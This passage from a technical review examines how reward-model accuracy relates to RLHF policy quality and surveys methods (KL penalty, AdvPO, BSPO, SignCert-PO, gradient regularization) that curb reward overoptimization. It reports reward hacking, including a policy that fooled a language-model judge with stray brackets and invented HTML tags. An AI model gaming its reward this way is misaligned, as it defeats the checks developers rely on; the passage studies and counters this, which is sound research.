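Across all 17 runs in these results, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.66. A benchmark can thus identify a broken reward model, but the highest scorer among these 14 was the worst choice for PPO. The policy trained with it improved by only 0.4 points, while one trained with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark improved by 6.1.

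Most of this reversal comes from the mismatch between reward model and policy. Among the nine matched reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. The mismatched reward models scored as high or higher but produced worse policies, even though the Llama and Tulu models both descend from the same pretrained model. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap, and Malik and colleagues don't establish what causes it. They reported each policy's best checkpoint, so these figures don't show any overoptimization later in training.

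*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine public reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Reward models that better predicted the preferences of Arena users produced more popular policies, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores, however, correlated negatively with popularity. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the least popular policy.

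With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The test labels and the final votes came from users of the same website, so the experiment shows that accuracy on the preferences of the people who judge the policy is useful, but not that accuracy on a general benchmark is useful. DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model than PPO does.

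The strongest positive result for reinforcement learning comes from robotics. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a video of a simulated robot and rates its progress on a task from 1 to 5. They used several checkpoints of this reward model, and the model it was built from, to train policies on three tasks. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83.

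This doesn't necessarily contradict the language model results, because Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by the average distance between predicted and true ratings. Suppose five attempts deserve ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a reward model gives them 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. Its ranking accuracy is 100%, but its average error is 1.08 points. Scores that are too close together therefore worsen the measure in *RoboReward* without affecting ranking accuracy. Most of the reward models also came from different stages of one training run, so they probably differed less in the kinds of errors they made than unrelated models would.

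A study from May 2026 found that higher-scoring reward models are not always less socially biased. An overall benchmark score can hide such a bias. If 2% of a benchmark's comparisons depend on a stereotype, a reward model can get all of them wrong and still score 98%.

### Accurate scores with small gaps

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically how an accurate reward model can lead to slow training. The explanation depends on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses that the policy is likely to write:

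$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model ranks all three pairs correctly but gives the responses nearly equal scores. Another ranks the two worse responses in the wrong order.

| True reward | Accurate model: score | Advantage | Less accurate model: score | Advantage |
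|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.3 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.57 |

The reward variance is 0.00007 for the accurate model and 0.18 for the other. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, the true reward initially rises at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,A_{\text{proxy}}(y)\,A_{\text{true}}(y)$$

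This comes to 0.0011 with the accurate model and 0.039 with the less accurate one, which gets a third of the pairs wrong. The policy therefore initially improves 35 times as fast with the less accurate model. Both reward models give the best response the highest score, so without a KL penalty both policies would eventually learn to write it.

The theorem applies to any language model that chooses each token with a softmax function. It states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

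$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is small, but hadn't ruled out that the gradient would grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't ensure fast training.

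Subtracting 0.49 from the accurate model's scores and multiplying by 50 would turn them into the true rewards. Because scale matters, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a common scale doesn't solve the problem when a reward model's scores vary mainly on responses the policy doesn't write. Suppose a reward model gives nonsense −5 and fluent answers between 4.9 and 5.1. Its scores vary widely for a weak policy that often writes nonsense, but hardly at all for a strong one that never does. Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

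They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used a public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. The table shows some of these reward models.

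| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The experiment used RLOO to train the policy, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The compressed gold reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For about the first two epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself.

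After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations may not hold generally. The advantage of high variance faded with longer training. True quality leveled off sooner with the proxies than with the gold reward, and sometimes began to fall.

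High reward variance didn't make up for poor accuracy in tests of public reward models. A 2-billion-parameter model produced the highest reward variance for every starting policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But the model was inaccurate, and training with it didn't produce the best policy.

### Dividing advantages by their standard deviation

If small score gaps slow training, a developer could enlarge them. GRPO in its usual form does this automatically by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

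$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

In the three-response example, the accurate model's advantages become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as those from the true reward. The less accurate model's become −0.32, −1.03 and 1.35. The true reward now rises at a rate of 0.136 with the accurate model and 0.093 with the other, so it rises about 47% faster with the accurate model. In this case, division removes the disadvantage of low variance entirely.

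The result depends on small score gaps being as reliable as large ones. If two equally good responses score 0.500 and 0.501 because of random error, division gives them advantages of −1 and 1, just as if they had scored 0 and 1. Without division, this error would have almost no effect. Division therefore makes it more important to rank close pairs correctly, and those are the pairs the reward model is most likely to misrank.

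The KL penalty can also limit the benefit. With a KL coefficient $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\beta=0.05$, the accurate model's scores would make the best response only 1.5 times as likely as the worst and raise the average true reward from 0.5 to just 0.57. The less accurate model's scores would raise it to almost 1. Dividing the reward changes this final policy only if the KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective, as in the original version of GRPO. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division scales both equally and the final policy stays the same.

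Experiments haven't established how much the division helps. Shang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested how well accuracy predicts training results and found a similar pattern with RLOO and GRPO. The two algorithms differ in more than the division, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that switching to GRPO isn't enough to make ranking accuracy a reliable predictor of training results.

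### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Shang and colleagues define an error as any difference between a response's proxy reward and its true reward, and they classify errors by their effect on how quickly true quality improves. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses, a simple softmax policy, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.

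The most familiar harmful error is when the reward model gives a bad response the highest score, so the policy learns to write it. Scoring a bad response above average but below the best response can also do harm, because the policy may spend a long time writing the bad one before it learns to write the best one.

An error in a response's score is usually harmless if the score is still below the policy's average. In the three-response example, the less accurate model gives the worst response a score of 0.3 instead of 0. The average score is 0.43, so training still makes that response less likely.

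An error can also be benign if the policy is extremely unlikely to write the response. But the theorem behind this guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, because the largest probability it allows for a given tolerance shrinks exponentially as training continues. This is consistent with the earlier point that optimization can make rare errors common. A response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts may be too common for the guarantee to apply.

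Beneficial errors, the surprising category, help the policy improve faster than it would with the true reward. They occur when the reward model scores a mediocre response too low and the policy is much more likely to produce that response than the best one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best response has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 1.42.

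In the simplest version of the policy, the number that determines a response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the response's advantage. This rate starts at 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one, which is nearly 18 times as fast. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response, and the average reward approaches 0.8. If the best response's probability has fallen to 0.1% by then, its advantage is only 0.2 and its growth rate is 0.0002, about 80 times slower than at the start. Shang and colleagues prove that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long if the best response is unlikely enough at the start.

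If the reward model had mistakenly given the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response would have had a positive advantage, and training would have moved directly toward it. This error helps only because the best response is available and correctly scored. A mediocre response is less of an obstacle if it resembles the best one, because making one more likely then tends to make the other more likely.

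The same effect appeared when the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. Each response had to satisfy two formatting rules, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule, and the other gave a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one rule was much easier at the start, policies trained with partial credit sometimes learned only the easier rule, while policies trained without it learned both. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

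Dividing by the standard deviation can't help if a group contains no example of the better response. If a policy satisfies both rules once in 1,000 attempts and each group has eight responses, more than 99% of groups will contain no fully correct response. Those groups provide no information without partial credit, so removing it works only when full success isn't too rare.

### Harm-aware accuracy

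Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For preference pairs, the formula is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in S}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y_l)<\max\big\{r(x,y_w),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

Here $\bar V(x)$ is the average proxy reward of responses sampled from the policy. In the three-response example, the less accurate model has a ranking accuracy of 67% but a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, because the rejected response in the one pair it misranks scores 0.3, below the average of 0.43. A second version of the metric gives more weight to pairs of responses that the policy is more likely to write.

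To test these measures, the team trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model to measure true quality. For each policy, they compared the reward models' accuracy with the improvement in true quality. They also calculated how much improvement a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model. If the best reward model raises true quality by 0.5 and the most accurate one raises it by 0.4, the loss is 20%.

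Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy and led to a smaller loss, but weighting by probability didn't consistently help. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was negative in some settings. The results were similar with another set of prompts, another gold reward model, and a GPT model as the judge.

Two weaknesses of the formula may help explain the low correlations. It ignores the size of the gaps, so a reward model with almost no variance can have perfect harm-aware accuracy. It also counts a wrong ranking as correct when both responses score below average, even if the preferred response is excellent and training would then make it less likely.

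### What to measure before training

For best-of-n sampling, ranking accuracy on a broad benchmark is a reasonable way to choose a reward model. A perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best response available, and reward variance doesn't matter because compressing the scores doesn't change which response is selected. The benchmark should still resemble the intended use. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on math problems had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but predicted results on general chat, code and safety less well.

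For reinforcement learning, the choice of test responses matters more. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score and tested which comparisons best predicted the policy's results. The most informative pairs for best-of-n sampling compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n sampling does, so the reward model soon has to distinguish good responses from better ones. A test set in which most rejected responses have obvious flaws would measure this ability poorly.

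Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses is sensible but may not predict the policy's performance much better. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, it raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. A stronger reason to test this way is Razin and colleagues' finding that reward models tended to cause overoptimization when they were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own. The policy's responses change during training, so a good result beforehand may no longer hold.

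Collecting more responses per prompt brings a modest benefit. With five responses instead of two, the correlations in Wen and colleagues' study rose by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the measure and the algorithm. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, the benefit for PPO largely disappeared. Checking a reward model's weakest area may be a better use of the budget. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in a reward model's worst categories was a slightly better predictor of the trained policy's popularity than average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

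These results favor a reward model that ranks the policy's better responses correctly and gives them clearly different scores. A developer can estimate both properties before training by sampling several responses per prompt. The variance of the scores matters most in short runs and when the algorithm doesn't rescale advantages. Accuracy on high-scoring responses matters more in long runs, because the policy has more time to exploit errors there.

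The reward model should also suit the policy it will train. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. For PPO, this means applying the recipe to a model from the policy's own family and using prompts like those in policy training. In their experiments, matching the reward model to the policy in these ways helped more than an extra 20 points on the benchmark.

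## How do reinforcement learning algorithms allow for an inaccurate reward?

A developer who has to use a fixed reward model can still change how the policy learns from the reward model's scores. The usual method keeps the policy close to its starting point. Newer methods penalize responses unlike the reward model's training data, give less weight to advantages that a small change in the reward model would reverse, or steer the policy away from regions where the reward changes abruptly. The methods differ mainly in what they treat as a sign that a score is unreliable.

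### What the KL penalty protects against and what it blocks

The KL penalty limits distribution shift by keeping the policy close to the reference model, which often generated the responses used to train the reward model. But the penalty depends only on probabilities, so it can prevent good changes and allow bad ones. With a coefficient of $\beta$, a response whose probability rises from $p$ to $q$ loses $\beta\log(q/p)$ points of reward. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives a flattering but wrong answer 5% of the time. Raising that share to 90% subtracts 0.29 points. If the reference model gives an excellent answer only once in 10,000 attempts, raising its share to 90% subtracts 0.91 points. When the reward model scores the two answers equally, the penalty therefore favors the wrong one.

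In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 policies on grade-school math problems and found that the penalty helped only when the reward was unreliable. When software checked the answers against a key, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When the answers were judged by a language model that the policy could fool, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it.

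No single KL coefficient solves this problem, because the reward model's accuracy on a response doesn't depend only on how likely the reference model is to write it. A reward model trained on responses from many language models may be reliable on some that this policy hardly ever writes, and unreliable on some that are only slightly unusual. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and supports it with an experiment. Policies trained with a KL penalty began to overoptimize at a smaller divergence from the starting policy than a policy trained with the paper's own method, which estimates how well the reward model's training data covers a response.

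### AdvPO and the worst plausible head

AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization) measures how unfamiliar a response's features are to the reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) treats the features as reliable and the head as uncertain, on the premise that a pretrained backbone produces features useful on many kinds of text, while the head's weights come only from the preference data.

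With $z$ as a response's features and $w$ as the head's weights, they first add up the features of every response in the reward model's training data:

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{responses}} z z^\top$$

The confidence region contains every head $w'$ that satisfies

$$(w'-w)^\top M\,(w'-w)\le b^2$$

where $b$ sets the size of the region. As with a Bayesian last layer, the region is narrow for features that are common in the data and wide for rare ones.

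AdvPO then trains the policy against the head in this region that gives it the lowest average reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w'}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w'^\top z]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w'^\top z_{\text{ref}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

The second term subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, such as a good human answer or a response from the supervised model. Let $g$ be the policy's average features minus those of the reference responses. The worst head then has an exact formula:

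$$w^{*}=w-\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}$$

It lowers the policy's lead over the reference responses by $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$.

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=b=1$, and the training data contain 99 responses with features (1, 0). $M$ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The reward model gives both features a weight of 1, and the policy exceeds the reference responses by 1 in each, so it appears to lead them by 2 points. The worst head has weights of 0.99 and 0.005. AdvPO therefore leaves the reward for the familiar feature almost unchanged but removes nearly all of the reward for the unfamiliar one, which reduces the lead to about 1 point. As the policy changes, so do $g$ and the worst head.

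Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response for its own uncertainty, as the variance rule for ensembles does. For example, take two responses with features (0, 1) and (0, −1), and reference responses whose features average zero. Both responses are equally unfamiliar, so separate penalties would take 1 point from each. But a head that overrates the first response must underrate the second by the same amount. If the policy writes them equally often, their average reward is the same under every head, so AdvPO subtracts nothing.

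The reference responses make the penalty zero when the policy's average features match theirs. Without them, the penalty would grow with the size of the policy's average features, even if the policy had not moved. The penalty also pulls the policy toward the reference responses, which helps only if those responses are good.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with reward models based on human preferences. They used both GPT-4 and human labelers to compare the responses, because GPT-4's judgments depended on the order of the responses. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost against four alternatives; the remaining comparisons were ties.

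| Opponent | Dialogue: wins / losses | Reddit summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Penalty on each response, same uncertainty estimate | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO beat a version of itself without reference responses by about as wide a margin as it beat PPO, and its lead over PPO was much smaller when PPO also used the references. Much of the gain on summaries therefore seems to come from the reference responses, which were high-quality and gave the policy extra information. The advantage was smaller on dialogue, where the references were uneven in quality.

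In a separate test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the estimated uncertainty generally rose as PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, so rising uncertainty was a warning sign of overoptimization.

The guarantee behind AdvPO's confidence region assumes an infinitely wide network, and it bounds the reward model's error only by the uncertainty plus a constant. The constant covers any part of true quality that a linear head can't extract from the features, so AdvPO misses errors in the backbone, just as an ensemble of heads on one backbone does.

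AdvPO's matrix also differs from the Bayesian last layer in *RewardUQ*, which uses the difference between the two responses in each pair. Preference labels carry no information about a feature that both responses share. If every training response is polite, AdvPO's matrix implies little uncertainty about the weight on politeness, although no pair contrasts a polite response with a rude one.

AdvPO can use a reward model that someone else trained, but computing $M$ requires that model's training responses, which developers often don't have.

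### BSPO and unsupported tokens

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), from Dai and colleagues, also checks whether a response resembles the reward model's training data, but does so one token at a time. Let $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ be the probability that token $a$ follows the text $s$ in those data. Dai and colleagues call this distribution the behavior policy, a term from offline reinforcement learning, and call a token supported if its probability is above zero. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice they replace zero with a very small threshold.

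BSPO uses this check to change the value function, which predicts the eventual reward of an unfinished response. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of adding token $a$ to the text $s$, the new rule is

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_D(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the standard Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the text with the new token added and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The second line gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, $Q_{\min}$. Suppose a half-written response has a value of 0.5 and $Q_{\min}$ is −5. An unsupported token then has an advantage of −5.5, even if the reward model would score the finished response very highly. The policy learns to avoid the token before it can exploit the reward model's error.

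Dai and colleagues present BSPO's ability to penalize unsupported tokens without affecting supported ones as a strength. They prove this only for a policy that has already stopped writing unsupported tokens. If a supported token has a 90% chance of being followed by tokens worth 1 and a 10% chance of being followed by an unsupported token worth −5, its value is 0.4, ignoring the discount, even though the continuations the reward model can score accurately are worth 1. This effect disappears as the policy stops writing unsupported tokens.

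They also prove that exact updates steadily improve the policy until it is the best, as measured by the reward model, of those that write only supported tokens. The theorem therefore protects against errors outside the training data but not against errors within it.

Later papers disagree about whether BSPO changes the reward model. Ono and colleagues describe it as a way of regularizing the reward model's training objective, while Dai and colleagues present it as a change to the value function. Its implementation does both. A single network called ScoreLM supplies the reward and the next-token probabilities, so it keeps its language-modeling head alongside the scoring head and trains on two losses:

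$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_D(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second term teaches the network to predict the text of the training responses. It barely affected accuracy on held-out comparisons at any of the three sizes tested. In the experiments, PPO with and without a KL penalty used scores from the same ScoreLM, so BSPO's advantage over them comes from its value function rather than the altered training. A developer could presumably get the next-token probabilities from a separate language model and leave the reward model unchanged, but this would use more memory.

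To check whether unsupported tokens identify unreliable scores, Dai and colleagues collected responses from throughout training and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of the pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained any unsupported ones. Some of this large difference may reflect length. If one token in 1,000 is unsupported, a 100-token response has about a 10% chance of containing one and a 500-token response has a 39% chance. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common late in training, when responses may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

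The policy experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply with the methods that overoptimized.

BSPO can still exclude good responses. If the training data contain only clumsy solutions to a type of problem, an elegant one may begin with a token that never follows the prompt in the data, and the policy will learn to avoid it even if the reward model would score it highly. Dai and colleagues also point out that on an unfamiliar prompt, the reward model may not be able to score any response reliably.

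### SignCert-PO and fragile advantages

Ono and colleagues' method, sign-certified policy optimization (SignCert-PO), needs no training data. It calculates how much the reward model's head would have to change to reverse the sign of each response's advantage.

For a reward model with a linear head, the score is $r=w^\top z$ plus a constant. Subtracting the group's average score cancels the constant and gives response $j$ an advantage of

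$$A_j=w^\top(z_j-\bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the group's average feature vector. If the head changes from $w$ to $w+\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(z_j-\bar z)$. For a change of a given length, the effect is greatest when $\delta$ points along $z_j-\bar z$, and it then equals the product of the two lengths. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

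$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert}$$

This is the radius within which the sign is safe. Now suppose the head could be wrong by any change of length up to $\epsilon$. The least favorable change moves the advantage toward zero, and possibly past it, by $\epsilon\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert$. The worst-case advantage is

$$\tilde A_j=\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j$$

SignCert-PO uses this value in place of the ordinary advantage, so each response gets a weight of $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. The table shows the calculation for two responses that are both at a distance of 2 from the group's average features, with $\epsilon=0.1$.

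| Advantage | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |

The first response loses 40% of its influence. The second response's weight becomes negative, so training now suppresses it even though the reward model rated it above average. Ono and colleagues deliberately keep such negative weights, reasoning that some plausible head would put the response on the other side of the average.

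The choice is debatable, because a fragile sign could be right or wrong, and a weight of zero would reflect that uncertainty more naturally. It also creates a jump at the average score. At the same distance and $\epsilon$, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.19 and an advantage of −0.01 becomes 0.19. Two responses with nearly equal scores receive substantial updates in opposite directions, and the one with the lower score is reinforced.

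These reversals are common. Ono and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ for each batch so that a fixed share of the responses have a radius smaller than $\epsilon$, and training reverses the update for those responses. The share was 40% in one set of experiments on summaries.

Ono and colleagues use a separate worst-case reward head for each response, while AdvPO uses one for all of them. A shared head couldn't be chosen by minimizing the sum of a group's advantages, because that sum is zero under every head. Separate heads avoid this problem but are more pessimistic, because no single head could be the worst for every response at once. Ono and colleagues argue that a shared head can't distinguish a response with a secure ranking from one with a fragile ranking. This is true, although AdvPO's correction does vary with a response's features.

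The method loses some precision because it doesn't use the training data. It assumes that every direction in feature space is equally uncertain, so it allows for the same error in a well-tested weight as in an untested one. Ono and colleagues show that a Bayesian version would replace the sphere of possible heads with an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where data are plentiful, but computing the ellipsoid requires the training pairs.

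The certificate also covers only changes to the head. If the backbone can change too, a smaller total change may flip the advantage's sign. To test whether the head's radius was still informative, the team randomly changed all of the reward model's parameters and recorded which signs stayed the same. The rank correlation between the radius and sign stability was 0.72, and the sign also matched the gold model's more often for responses with a larger radius. These results are partly unsurprising, since a large advantage is harder to reverse by any means.

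Computing the radius takes little extra work because the reward model has already produced the features. In most of the team's tests, SignCert-PO gave better results than the group-based algorithm it modifies. It widened the range of KL coefficients that worked, but it still needs the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001 on the summarization task, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

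### Gradient regularization and flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind SignCert-PO, look for a warning in the shape of the reward. When a policy exploits a judge, a small change in its behavior may bring a sudden large gain, for example when odd formatting makes a wrong answer score highly. Gradient regularization steers training away from such sharp peaks. It penalizes the squared length of the policy gradient:

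$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, even a sharp one, so the penalty has its effect on the way up, where a sharp peak has steep slopes.

The argument that this keeps the reward accurate has three steps:

1. A penalty on the gradient favors flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly alter its average reward.
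2. At a flat optimum, similar responses rarely receive very different proxy rewards.
3. Similar responses deserve similar true rewards, so wherever their proxy rewards differ sharply, the proxy must be wrong.

The first step is a familiar result from supervised learning. For the second, the proof assumes that a response is a point in continuous space, that the policy draws it from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with fixed spread, and that the proxy reward has no abrupt changes of slope. The third step assumes a smooth true reward, meaning that two responses at distance $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy lie within $\delta$ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss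 by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

For example, if nearby responses can differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but 10% of pairs are nearby and differ by more than 3 in proxy reward, the excess loss is at least 0.022. Reducing $P$ to zero lowers this minimum to zero, but the actual loss may not fall, because the proxy may be wrong in ways that involve no sharp differences.

Language fits the assumptions poorly because text consists of discrete tokens, with no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Inserting "not" into a sentence adds only one word but may reverse the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they acknowledge that in math the true reward arguably jumps from one to zero when the answer is wrong.

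The exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, so they estimate it with a trial step. They compute the gradient $g$ at the current parameters, move a short way in that direction, and compute the gradient $g'$ there. The update is

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta\left(g-\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\rho}\right),\qquad g'=\nabla J(\phi+\rho g)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ sets the length of the trial step. Suppose there is one parameter, the slope is 2 now and 2.5 after the trial step, $\rho=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.2$. The slope is getting steeper, so the rule subtracts $0.2\times 0.5/0.1=1$ and halves the update. If the slope had stayed at 2, the update would have been unchanged. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, which keeps the method cheap. In one math experiment, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the policy update took 0.15 seconds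 instead of 0.06.

The table compares policies trained with no safeguard, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization alone. The chat figures are win rates against a set of reference responses. GPT-4.1 nano both provided the preference labels and judged the responses. The math figures are accuracy on test problems.

| Task and reward | Policy size | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
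|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math, answer key | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, answer key | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

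Gradient regularization did best in every row. The gain was largest with the language-model judge. Although this judge could see the correct answer, the policy trained without regularization learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The length of the gradient rose just as the policy began doing this. On chat, the team repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three reward models, and gradient regularization helped most with the weaker ones.

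Gradient regularization also helped when software checked final answers against an answer key, which complicates the explanation because software can't misjudge a final answer in the way a reward model can. Some of the gain came from balancing two rewards, because the policy trained without regularization concentrated on a bonus for correct formatting. On a harder set of math problems, accuracy on the most difficult fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2% between steps 250 and 1,000 with regularization, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. Steadier training may therefore account for part of the improvement in the other tests too.

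The same paper offers a new explanation for why periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy helps, as OCRM does. On Reddit summaries, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. In theory, $i$ rounds of fully optimized training with resets end at the same policy as a single round with the KL coefficient $\beta$ divided by $i$, since each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. However, training with a weaker coefficient never performed as well as training with resets.

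Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank once the reward leveled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses shrank with it. This fits the theory, but it shows only a correlation between the gradient and the loss.

### Errors that trigger none of the safeguards

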